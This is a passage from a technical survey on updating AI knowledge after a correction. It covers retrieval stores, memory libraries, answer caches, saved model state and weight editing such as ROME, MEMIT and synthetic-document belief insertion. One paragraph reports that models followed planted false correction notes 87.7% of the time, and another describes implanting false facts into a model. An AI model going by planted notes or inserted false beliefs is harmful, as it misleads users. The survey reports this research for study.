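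Murshed also compared two methods that returned the same first result for all 468 questions. One kept the old versions lower in the list, and the other removed them. Qwen answered 32.7% of the questions correctly when the old versions were kept and 98.3% when they were removed. GLM answered 68.4% and 97.9% correctly. A company that checks only whether its search ranks the corrected text first would not detect this difference.

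Showing the year almost eliminates the problem, which fits Gracia's finding that larger models take account of a label in the prompt. For the company in Lille, adding the years would take much less work than deciding which old chunks to remove, but every chunk would need a reliable date, including any that lost theirs when the program split the document.

### Recognising statements about the same fact

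Overwriting removes the old statement only if the program detects that the new one is about the same fact. Exact name matching works well in the tables above because every sentence there contains the full name. In another test, Murshed kept the full name in the first sentence about each fact and shortened it in later ones where possible, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard".

| How the program matches statements | Current value first, full names | Current value first, shortened names |
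|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Approximate spelling match with the same list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List that includes every short form | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Approximate match, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| A language model (GLM-4.6) decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |

Exact matching failed because the program treated "Ebrard" as a new subject and left the old entry in place. A language model, GLM, was not a good substitute. It was given the four most similar stored statements, usually including the right one, but often returned no match. However, it had no list of names, so the comparison with the other methods is not quite fair.

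Approximate matching did better without extra model calls, and better still when the program also used it to identify the subject of each question. But its list of names contained only the subjects of the test questions. When Murshed extended the list to 2,995 names, the gap between approximate matching of stored statements and perfect matching grew from 11.3 to 28.6 points. Matching by spelling also doesn't work for nicknames such as "VR46" for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi.

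Legal documents have the same problem. A later text may refer to Directive 2002/15/EC as "the 2002 directive" or simply "the directive", and a program that matches on the full title would add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

### Overwriting or invalidating

Invalidation keeps the old entry, marks it as superseded and favors valid entries in search. Murshed found that, with full names and a good list, invalidation was as accurate as overwriting (97.2%), but the store held 995 entries instead of 467. With the less reliable similarity threshold, invalidation was less accurate than overwriting (82.1% against 85.9%).

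Keeping old entries allows a mistake to be undone. With the threshold, overwriting replaced an unrelated fact 73 times and left 26 facts with no entry. *MoM* (2026), a paper on agent memory, makes the same objection to systems that overwrite. How a system presents old entries to the model also matters. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly from separate dated entries that included superseded ones, and 79 of 81 when the history was written out as prose.

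Overwriting usually keeps the last statement to arrive, even if it is out of date. In Murshed's test, the accuracy of overwriting by exact name fell from 97.2% to 72.9% when old reports arrived late for a quarter of the facts, and to 48.6% when they did for half. Invalidation has the same weakness if it goes by order of arrival. The company could have this problem if it indexed the corrected directive first and the Senate copy a week later. The store would then contain only the wrong value, with no contradiction to alert anyone.

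A program can avoid this by overwriting only when the new statement has a later date, which kept accuracy at 97.2% in the same test. This method depends on correct dates, and accuracy fell to 48.8% when they were shuffled. For the directive, the program would need the date of each version of the text rather than the date of download, which would make the Senate copy look like the newest.

A correction should also be recorded differently from a change. Yadav's system closes an old entry when a new value replaces it, which is right for a configuration setting that was valid until someone changed it. If the company did the same with Article 9(b), its records would wrongly show the one-year minimum as valid until the corrigendum appeared. Databases can avoid this by storing two periods for each entry, one for when the fact was true and one for when the database contained it. "One year" would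 then have no period of validity, but the company could still look up which answers it gave hauliers while the error was in its store.

### Four memory systems

An AI agent often has a memory where it saves facts from conversations and documents for later use. Murshed tested three software libraries that provide such a memory (Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem) on 150 of the StaleBench facts. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a method from *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In all four, a language model helps decide what to store or change. The last two columns below give the share of questions that Qwen answered correctly from the top five results, without dates.

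| System, and the model that manages its memory | Current value first | Old and current values both in the top five | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, shortened names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0 2.0.11, Qwen | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Mem0 0.1.118, Qwen | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Graphiti as installed, Qwen | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
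| Graphiti, valid entries first, Qwen | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem, Qwen | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem, GLM | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE, Qwen | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE, GLM | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The older version of Mem0 compares each new statement with similar memories and can add, update or delete entries. The newer version's standard way of adding information can only add entries, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories without updating any. With Qwen, the older version sometimes changed a memory's label but left the old text in place. When Murshed scored it by those labels, the current value seemed to come first for 91.3% of questions, but the text contained the current value for only 57.3%. An audit of such a system therefore has to check the stored text, because the log may record an update that never changed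 it.

Graphiti uses invalidation, and marked 157 entries as superseded for 179 changes in the data. Its default search ignores these marks and returns old and valid entries together. Putting the valid entries first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3% without changing the stored data. *Ground Truth First* reports that on MemoryAgentBench, another test of updated facts, Mem0 scored 18.0 and Zep, the product built on Graphiti, scored 7.0. Such scores may not apply to another installation because they depend heavily on the version and search settings.

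LangMem rewrites existing memories, and the results depended heavily on the model. Qwen mostly produced short, updated statements. GLM combined facts into career histories that named both old and current values. A quarter of the top memories mentioned years after 2020, which the supplied statements did not cover, so GLM had added information from its training. If a memory system added information this way when rewriting a corrected fact, it could put an error from the model's weights back into a store that someone had just corrected.

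ERASE goes furthest in changing stored entries. When a document arrives, it retrieves the most similar entries and uses a model to check whether each is still true. The model keeps each entry, marks it as false or rewrites it, then adds the new facts. Murshed's version, which deletes false entries, performed best of the four when it used GLM. With Qwen, it also deleted facts unrelated to the new statement, and for 13.3% of the questions the results contained no version of the fact.

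Of the four, only ERASE was designed to update other facts that depend on a changed one. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues found that it beat plain retrieval by 6 to 13 percentage points on news articles and on conversations that stated every change directly. It did much worse on conversations with ripple effects, where a person might mention a new job without naming their new colleagues, and the system has to work out that the list of colleagues has changed. On questions whose answers had changed once in these conversations, the larger of their two models, Mixtral, scored 20.1% with ERASE, 20.9% with plain retrieval and 43.2% with the whole conversation in its prompt. Li and colleagues found that ERASE's search often missed the dependent facts, because it looks for similar text and a dependent fact may be about something else. A stored note that a haulier can throw out its 2024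 files in March 2026 shares little wording with a corrigendum to Article 9(b), so ERASE might never retrieve the note for checking.

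## Experiments on answer caches and saved model state

A semantic cache returns stored answers without searching the vector store, so re-indexing a corrected document does not change them. The company in Lille could correct every chunk and still tell hauliers "at least one year". *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) explains that processors avoid this problem in hardware by marking cached copies of data as invalid when a program changes that data. An answer cache has no such built-in link between an answer and its source. It can discard answers after a certain time or record which sources each answer came from.

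### Expiry by age

A single time limit suits few questions, because a sports score goes out of date in minutes and a country's capital may stay the same for centuries. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes FreshCache, which uses a saved item's age and the kind of question to estimate the probability that the item is stale. FreshCache saves the final answer, the list of page addresses and the text of the pages from each web search. The highest estimated risk at which it will reuse an item, called the error budget, is 10% for answers, 20% for address lists and 35% for page text. If an answer is too risky, FreshCache tries to reuse the address list and writes a new answer from the pages, downloading again any whose saved text is too old.

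The estimated risk for an item of age t is

P = 1 − 2^(−m·t/h).

Here h is the half-life, the time in which half the pages for that kind of question are expected to change. The multiplier m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for address lists and 1 for page text. Mansoor and colleagues estimated the half-lives by downloading the same pages repeatedly. They got 22 days for timeless facts such as definitions, 16 days for slowly changing facts such as company policies, 15 hours for news and financial facts, and 3 hours for live scores and prices.

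A question about record-keeping duties would probably count as slowly changing. To find how long FreshCache may reuse the answer, set P to 0.10 and h to 16 days:

2^(−1.5t/16) = 0.90, so t = 16 × 0.152 / 1.5 ≈ 1.6 days.

The same calculation gives 4.3 days for the address list and 9.9 days for the page text. These limits can add up, because FreshCache treats an answer written from 9.9-day-old page text as new and may reuse it for another 1.6 days. If the publisher corrected an error just after the first download, the error could therefore keep reaching users for more than 11 days.

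To test the system, Mansoor and colleagues collected 8,072 questions in English and Korean and added paraphrases to bring the total to 31,201. They downloaded the pages behind each answer again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days, and counted a reused item as stale if any of its pages had changed. The table gives the results at 24 hours. Of the earlier designs, SemanticTTL uses fixed time limits, vCache learns how similar two questions must be to share an answer, and SCALM favors frequently requested answers.

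| Cache | Reused items that were stale | Searches avoided |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticTTL | 14.9% | 72% |
| vCache | 7.2% | 47% |
| SCALM | 5.2% | 96% |
| FreshCache's three tiers with fixed time limits | 23.1% | 99% |
| FreshCache with the formula | 3.3% | 98% |
| FreshCache with a small neural network | 0.1% | 97% |

The neural network replaces the class average with an estimate for each question, based on 25 features such as how often pages on the same site had changed. Its advantage did not carry over to other data. On EvolvingQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, it reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those answers were out of date. On a set of daily news, sports and finance questions, it reused almost nothing, while the formula allowed reuse for 25.1% of questions, and 16.3% of the reused answers were out of date.

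In other ways the benchmark overstates the harm. A language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 page changes would make the saved answer wrong, and the rest were changes such as new banners. The avoided searches also include many cases where FreshCache reused only the address list and wrote a fresh answer.

A cache can also check with a web server whether a page has changed. It sends back the date or version tag that came with the page, and the server either confirms that nothing has changed or sends the whole page again. Mansoor and colleagues tried this on 53 live pages, and only six of the servers (11.3%) confirmed that the page was unchanged. Some of the other pages may have changed, but most of the servers probably ignored the tag. Even a correct confirmation would mislead the company about the Senate copy of the directive, because the correction is in a separate notice.

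### Invalidation by source

FreshCache's limits reflect how often pages of a given kind change on average, so when a publisher corrects one page, the formula gives that page the same risk as every other page of its class and age. The cache keeps reusing the wrong answer until the limit, then discards it along with all the correct answers that are equally old. But the method needs no lineage, and if the page itself changes, it limits the delay even when nobody at the company has noticed the correction.

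Event-driven invalidation removes an answer when its source changes, whatever the answer's age. Zeng and Jin (2026), in *FinCacheServe*, built such a cache for questions about company filings. It saves each answer with the identifiers and versions of the documents used and fingerprints of the retrieved text and any calculation. It also keeps a reverse index from each document to the answers that depend on it. When a new version of a filing arrives, the cache uses this index to find and remove those answers. In a test with 100,000 answers in an ordinary database, removing the roughly 16 that depended on one document nearly always took less than a tenth of a second.

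Zeng and Jin compared caches on 208 requests that included paraphrases and changes to filings:

| Cache | Calls to the language model avoided | Stale outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | 27 | 46 |
| FinCacheServe without invalidation | 110 | 46 |
| FinCacheServe | 110 | 0 |

Invalidation removed all the stale outputs without reducing reuse. In a longer run of 2,230 requests, however, the cache with a fixed time limit produced only one stale output, so the benefit depends on how often sources change while people are asking about them. The lack of stale outputs with invalidation also follows almost directly from the design, because Zeng and Jin count an output as stale only if it conflicts with a recorded version or fingerprint.

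This is a serious limit for the company in Lille. The reverse index would connect "at least one year" to the Senate copy, but the corrigendum would not change that copy's version number, so the cache would keep the answer. Someone has to record that the corrigendum corrects the copy. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) argues for similar records in caches of judgments about AI agents' work, where a result can also go stale because someone changed the question or the model that judged it.

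A cache can instead check its sources each time someone asks a question. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes a system that searches the document store for every question before deciding whether a saved answer is still safe to use. The system reuses the answer only if the new question is similar to the earlier one, the search retrieves largely the same chunks, and the version numbers match. At least 60% of the answer's content words must also occur in the newly retrieved text.

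One of Shah's tests changed numbers in the source documents, much as the corrigendum does. An ordinary semantic cache gave wrong saved answers to 35% of all questions on one dataset and 51.5% on another. With the checks, these shares fell to 0% and 1.5%. Stale sources caused only some of the errors, since the ordinary cache also gave wrong answers to 15% and 26% of questions when the documents had not changed and users repeated earlier questions. The checks also removed most of the benefit of caching. In the test with changed numbers, the system reused answers for at most 2% of questions, and across all kinds of traffic its typical response time was only about 4% to 6% shorter than with no cache.

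Removing the word check increased the share of wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, while removing the version check made almost no difference. The word check may not be the more useful of the two for a short correction in a long answer. For example, if a saved answer has eight content words and the correction changes "one" and "year" to "two" and "years", the other six may all occur in the corrected text. That is a 75% match, which is enough to pass the word check. The version check would catch the change if the company had updated the document.

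### Why one changed word affects the words after it

To fill a key-value cache, a model processes the text's tokens through a series of layers. At each layer it computes two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which later tokens use to determine how relevant this token is to them, and a value, which contains the information they take from it. Leaving out the adjustment for position, *PatchKV* (2026) writes the key and value of token i at layer l as

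Kᵢˡ = W_K hᵢˡ⁻¹ and Vᵢˡ = W_V hᵢˡ⁻¹,

where W_K and W_V are fixed tables of weights for that layer, and hᵢˡ⁻¹ is the model's representation of the token after the layer below.

Before the first layer, a token's representation depends only on the token itself. The first layer then mixes in the values of all earlier tokens, so from the second layer up, every key and value depends on the whole text so far. In the sentence "The minimum is one year, after which the company may destroy the files", changing "one" to "two" leaves the saved state for "The minimum is" valid. The state for the unchanged word "destroy" has to change because it was computed from the old period.

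Standard prefix caches handle this safely. *Callo* (2026) explains that they reuse saved state only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. Once the company's program sends the corrected chunk, the model recomputes everything from the changed word onward. Apart from rounding, this meets the rebuild standard, but recomputing a long text for one word takes time. Errors can arise when a system skips some of this work, or when it stores state by document name without checking whether the text has changed.

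### Repairing saved state

Recomputing only the changed words in a saved model state can leave the old answer in place. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) tested this with a rule that a customer may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". After the model had processed the text, Li changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed the state of that word alone. The model still allowed the cancellation. It had computed the decision while processing the original text, and the saved state of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks, contained the result. In the main experiments, the state of the status word accounted for less than 1% of the decision. Recomputing everything after that word fully restored the correct decision.

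The shortcut did work when the model reasoned in writing before answering, because it then reread the status. In Li's main test on Qwen3-8B, changing only the status word gave the right decision every time with written reasoning and never without it. This kind of edit is therefore riskier when the model gives a quick factual answer.

Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, measured how much text needs recomputing after a factual edit. They inserted a short invented record into about 5,000 tokens of other text, changed one fact and asked two kinds of question. A direct question asked for the changed value. A derived question needed a second step. For example, the edit changed a person's code name, and the answer was in an unchanged table of code names and values.

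Recomputing the edited words was enough for direct questions. For derived questions, the system also recomputed the next 32 tokens, which normally covered the table. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters then gave the new answer 95% to 100% of the time, and the repair was 13 to 21 times faster than processing the whole text again. When Mao and colleagues moved the table at least 250 tokens away, the models gave the new answer 4% of the time or less.

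Choosing 32 tokens that seemed more important did not solve the problem. When the model recomputes a token's state, it reads the saved state of earlier tokens, and most of that is still stale. Recomputing a continuous stretch works better because each token can draw on the corrected state of the tokens just before it. In the directive, a provision that depends on Article 9(b) may be several pages away, so the company would do better to recompute the rest of the document. The experiments covered only edits that kept the number of tokens the same.

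### Corrections placed beside the old text

A system can add a note with the correction instead of repairing the saved state. In Li's tests, a late note that named the changed field, gave its new value and said that it overrode earlier conclusions restored the right decision. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, found that notes written in ordinary prose worked much less well. Almost all of Shepard's results come from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is far less capable than the best current models.

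Each test paired a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact with 1 to 512 update sentences, exactly one of which corrected that fact. The questions were two-hop, meaning they required combining two separately stated facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and incorrectly from the old one. The share of these that the model answered correctly from the old text plus the updates therefore measures how often it used the correction.

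| How the model received the updates | 1 update | 512 updates |
|---|---|---|
| All updates as text | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| Only the updates most relevant to the question | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| Saved state, computed with the old text in view | 33.7% | 1.6% |
| Saved state, computed from each update alone | 3.1% | 3.5% |

When given one correction and no other updates, the model used the correction on about a third of the questions. It used the correction less often as other updates were added, mostly because of their content. When Shepard replaced those updates with equally long sentences that revised nothing, use of the correction fell much less. The model did better on questions about a single fact. With the best way of presenting updates, the share of right answers rose from about 63% with one update to about 80% with 32, then leveled off.

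### Naming the question

Shepard next gave the model one correction at a time and varied its wording.

| Form of the correction | Share of questions on which the model used it |
|---|---|
| Prose that names the question it answers | 92.9% |
| Template with the question and a labeled answer | 92.4% |
| The revised fact alone | 44.4% |
| Revision in the style of the original text | About 34% |
| Labeled new value, without the question | 10.6% |

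The results were within one percentage point whether Shepard added the correction as text or as saved state. A smaller check on Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with 58.2% for the realistic revision and 94.3% for the template.

This may explain why Li's notes worked so well. They specified the field that decided the question, while Shepard's realistic revisions left the model to work out the connection. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. An official corrigendum gives the article and the new wording, but not the questions that depend on them. The company might get better results from a note such as "How long must a haulier keep working-time records? At least two years." It would also need notes for derived questions, such as whether the directive's minimum still covers records from 2024.

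The model followed false notes almost as often as true ones. When Shepard put a wrong answer of the right type into the same template, the model gave that answer on 87.7% of questions and never gave the true one. Without a note, it gave the same wrong answer on 0.9% of questions. Anyone who can add notes to the company's assistant could therefore change its answers, and a mistake in a well-worded note could do more harm than the original error.

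### Rebuilding compressed memories

A full key-value cache stores an entry for every token and can take up a lot of memory. A cartridge is a smaller set of keys and values that a developer trains to imitate the full cache. The model generates thousands of practice conversations about the text, and training adjusts the cartridge, but not the model's weights, until the model answers from it roughly as it would from the full text. Notes that named the question also worked with cartridges. In a test on patient records, they raised accuracy on outdated facts by 45 to 64.5 percentage points across cartridges and full caches.

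Rebuilding a full cache requires one pass through the corrected text, but rebuilding a cartridge requires more training. Shepard started with a cartridge for one patient record and added 13 more records one at a time, each time continuing from the previous cartridge. Some versions used replay, which mixes practice conversations about earlier records into the new training data.

| Method | Accuracy after 13 additions | Computing time for the last rebuild |
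|---|---|---|
| No updates | 35.0% | None |
| New record only | 37.5% | 0.34 GPU-hours |
| New record, with half the older conversations | 51.8% | 2.62 GPU-hours |
| New record, with all the older conversations | 52.5% | 5.35 GPU-hours |
| Fresh training on all the records | 46.4% | 5.03 GPU-hours |

Without replay, rebuilding the cartridge 13 times brought no measurable gain over never updating it. With half the older conversations replayed, a rebuild took about half as long as fresh training. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so it does not show that replay was better than fresh training. Shepard did not test replaying shares between zero and half, which might take even less time.

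If each document had its own cartridge, correcting a document would mean rebuilding only that cartridge, much as shards limit how much of a model must be rebuilt. But when Shepard loaded eight cartridges together, accuracy fell from 60% to about 34%. Removing duplicate start-of-text markers raised it to 47.5%, recovering about half the loss.

The rebuilds added new records but did not correct old ones. This matters for replay because, if the company's practice conversations include the one-year minimum, replaying them would train the error back into the corrected cartridge. The company would first have to find and rewrite those conversations, including any that apply the rule to a date without mentioning "one year".

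## Experiments on editing a fact in a model's weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to alter one fact at a time, without a full training run. Researchers have tested it mostly on open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, which are far less capable than the best current models.

### How ROME changes one fact

Many editing methods build on ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Using causal tracing, they usually located facts at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer.

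Each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time. Its last step multiplies a list of numbers k by a table of weights W. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is a key and the product Wk is the value stored under it. These keys and values are different from those in a key-value cache.

Suppose the company in Lille wants its model to complete "The minimum period for keeping records under Directive 2002/15/EC is" with "two years". Following the description in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the program would:

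1. run the prompt and record k\*, the input to W at the last token of "Directive 2002/15/EC";
2. search by gradient descent for a value v\* that makes the model answer "two years" when v\* replaces Wk\*;
3. add a table of changes Δ to W, so that (W + Δ)k\* = v\*.

Many different tables would satisfy the last condition, and ROME uses the one that least disturbs the values of other keys. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over the keys from a large sample of ordinary text, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The average squared disturbance is then the trace of ΔCΔᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries). Minimising it under the condition gives

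Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The first bracket is a column containing the change that the new fact requires in the value. The second is a row that determines how strongly each key receives that change. The denominator is a number that makes Δk\* exactly equal to v\* − Wk\*. The method gets its name from the fact that a column multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one.

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

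Δk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Every key receives the same change, scaled by its overlap with k\*. If C were the identity matrix, a key as long as k\* with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it would receive 60% of the change. If a haulier asks about "time sheets" without naming the directive, the resulting key may overlap little with k\*, and the haulier would then still get the old answer. The change can also affect questions about other facts if they begin with the directive's name. The model computes the key before it processes the rest of the question, so a question about maximum working hours has the same key as one about records and receives the full change.

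### Editing many facts

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, changes many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K are the keys of the new facts and the columns of M are their target values. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones. For a single fact with k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 9, for example, MEMIT's formula moves the value nine-tenths of the way to its target. The method has handled up to 10,000 edits. It still treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as two facts that need separate edits, according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced it.

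AlphaEdit, published by Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2025, adds stronger protection for other facts. It puts keys whose values should stay the same into a matrix K₀ and computes a projection P for which PK₀ = 0. Adding ΔP to the weights instead of Δ leaves the values of those keys unchanged, because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. The values of keys outside the span of K₀'s columns may still change.

### Prompts and synthetic documents

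A developer can also put the new fact in the prompt. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) started each prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This requires no training, but the program has to supply the fact with every relevant question.

Synthetic-document training changes the weights by ordinary fine-tuning. In the version that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested in *Believe It or Not*, a developer first describes a world in which the fact is true, including the fact's background and consequences. A language model then plans and writes 40,000 varied documents from that description, such as news articles and textbook passages, and each document is given a special tag at the start. The developer trains the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and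 web pages, the model tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

The synthetic documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. ROME needs only a sentence, but that sentence gives the model no information about what else follows from the new fact.

### The ripple effect

Cohen and colleagues formally define the ripple effect. Let G be the set of facts encoded in a model, each written as a triplet (e, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit δ replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o′). The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of other triplets that the model must add, change or delete in G to match the world after the edit. They call its size, |R(δ)|, the edit's severity. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city.

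Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks facts within two steps of the edit. The table illustrates its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
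| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, the same person, has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

These criteria test whether a model can combine facts, but not whether it can calculate with them. The question about destroying records in March 2026 requires adding two years to a date, so a good score on RippleEdits would not guarantee the right answer.

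The benchmark's published breakdown lists 2,000 edits that add recent facts and 2,000 that replace known facts with false ones, half of them about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked on the direct question, and only test questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% across the models. Putting the fact in the prompt did better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion).

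When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the model passed 53.8% of the logical generalization tests for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. They suggest that edits to popular subjects affect more facts. They also examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of these cases and otherwise gave no answer or a new wrong one. An edited legal assistant could therefore give hauliers a period that neither version of the directive contains.

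Scores from different methods are hard to compare because each method has its own set of successful edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark's protocol to 100 edits, and between 18 and 99 passed the first check, depending on the model and method.

Also in 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues released MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that link an edited fact to other facts through several steps. For example, after an edit changes a footballer's team, a question might ask for the capital of the country where the new team plays. MQuAKE tests one kind of consequence in more depth than RippleEdits, which covers several. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that edited models still often fail such questions because the edit is fitted too closely to the sentence used to make it.

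### Why some facts change and others do not

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the directions in which two facts pull the weights. For a question q and answer a, the gradient ∇p(a|q) gives the direction in which changing the weights most increases the answer's probability. Their measure for facts x and y is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

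GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇p(aₓ|qₓ), ∇p(a_y|q_y)).

If an edit moves the weights a small distance η along the gradient for one fact's answer, the probability of a second fact's answer changes by about η times the dot product of the two answers' gradients. Facts with similar gradients should therefore change together, even if they are not logically related.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT and found that edits spread better between facts with similar gradients. The correlation between gradient similarity and how well edits spread was as high as 0.85. They also studied failures. For example, after an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients. Models also answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and the gradient for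 that wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

In the third case, gradients for the same fact in Chinese and English had almost no similarity, and edits made in one language mostly failed in the other. This is a problem for a law that exists in many languages. If the company edited its model with an English sentence, the model might still tell a haulier who asked in French that the minimum is one year.

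The evidence that unrelated facts also change is mixed. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with gradient similarity on the two RippleEdits criteria where facts should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared keys instead in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, edits reached 62.5% of the facts that should change and damaged 64.7% of those that should not. The pattern was clearer here, with more damage when the keys of the facts to preserve were close to the edited key, as the ROME formula would predict. Both studies are correlational, so something else could explain both the similarity and the spread of edits to other facts.

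Such measures can still help a developer choose which facts to check after an edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict ripple effects from the model's internal state at a single layer, without computing gradients. Their scores' rank correlation with the actual effects was on average 62.2% higher than that of earlier measures.

### Training an editor to spread changes

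MEND, from Mitchell's group at Stanford, uses a second neural network to adjust the gradient of a new fact before applying it to the model. The group trained this editor so that the edited model also gives the new answer to paraphrases of the question. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) instead trained the editor on questions about the fact's consequences. Each training step applies an adjusted gradient, tests the edited model on these questions, and updates the editor to improve the answers.

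The first test of PropMEND used RippleEdits and a model with 1 billion weights. For 31.9% of the test questions, the answer appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could succeed by repeating it. On questions about an edit's consequences where the answer did not appear in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. MEMIT scored 12.7% and the unedited model 9.2%. PropMEND also raised scores on questions about facts that the edits should not have changed, from 27.7% to 35.4%, so it may have taught the model some general question-answering skill.

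RippleEdits includes many obscure facts that a small model does not know, so Liu, Durrett and Choi built a second test around well-known countries, people and companies. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights. For example, a new fact might be that an invented person was born in the United States, and a question might be what currency that person's country of birth uses.

| Method | Correct, familiar subjects and relations | Correct, unfamiliar subjects and relations |
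|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training | 98.5% | 17.8% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 51.9% |

"Familiar" means that the subjects and relations occurred in the editor's training. The editor's performance depended heavily on training with questions. When Liu, Durrett and Choi trained a smaller version on paraphrases instead, its score in the first column fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. But the larger editor's near-perfect score did not extend to new subject matter. The company could train an editor on questions about retention periods and dates, but the table gives little reason to expect that editor to work on other kinds of provision.

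For each edit, Huang and colleagues' program uses logical rules and a language model to list related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It plans all the changes together and makes them with AlphaEdit's projection. The program rejects an edit if the plan seems unlikely to produce the new answers, and it rejected 3.7% of requests.

On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the three scores for spreading changes rose from 43–63% with AlphaEdit to 58–73%. The two scores for preserving other facts rose from 55.7% to 72.4% and from 41.4% to 63.8%. These are large improvements over older methods, but every method in the comparison received the list of related facts, so the test measures how well a method carries out a list of changes, not whether a model can work out the list from one correction. If the list left out the question about records from 2024, the model could still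 answer it wrongly.

### How deeply a model adopts a new fact

Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth", or how closely an inserted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and compared prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic-document training. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F.

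The researchers used three kinds of test. To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. For the third kind of test, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to distinguish true from false statements by the model's internal state.

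Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests, often changing one consequence of a fact without producing a consistent set of answers. AlphaEdit works on single statements, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each fact's long description into many short claims, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Giving it more versions of each claim did not help.

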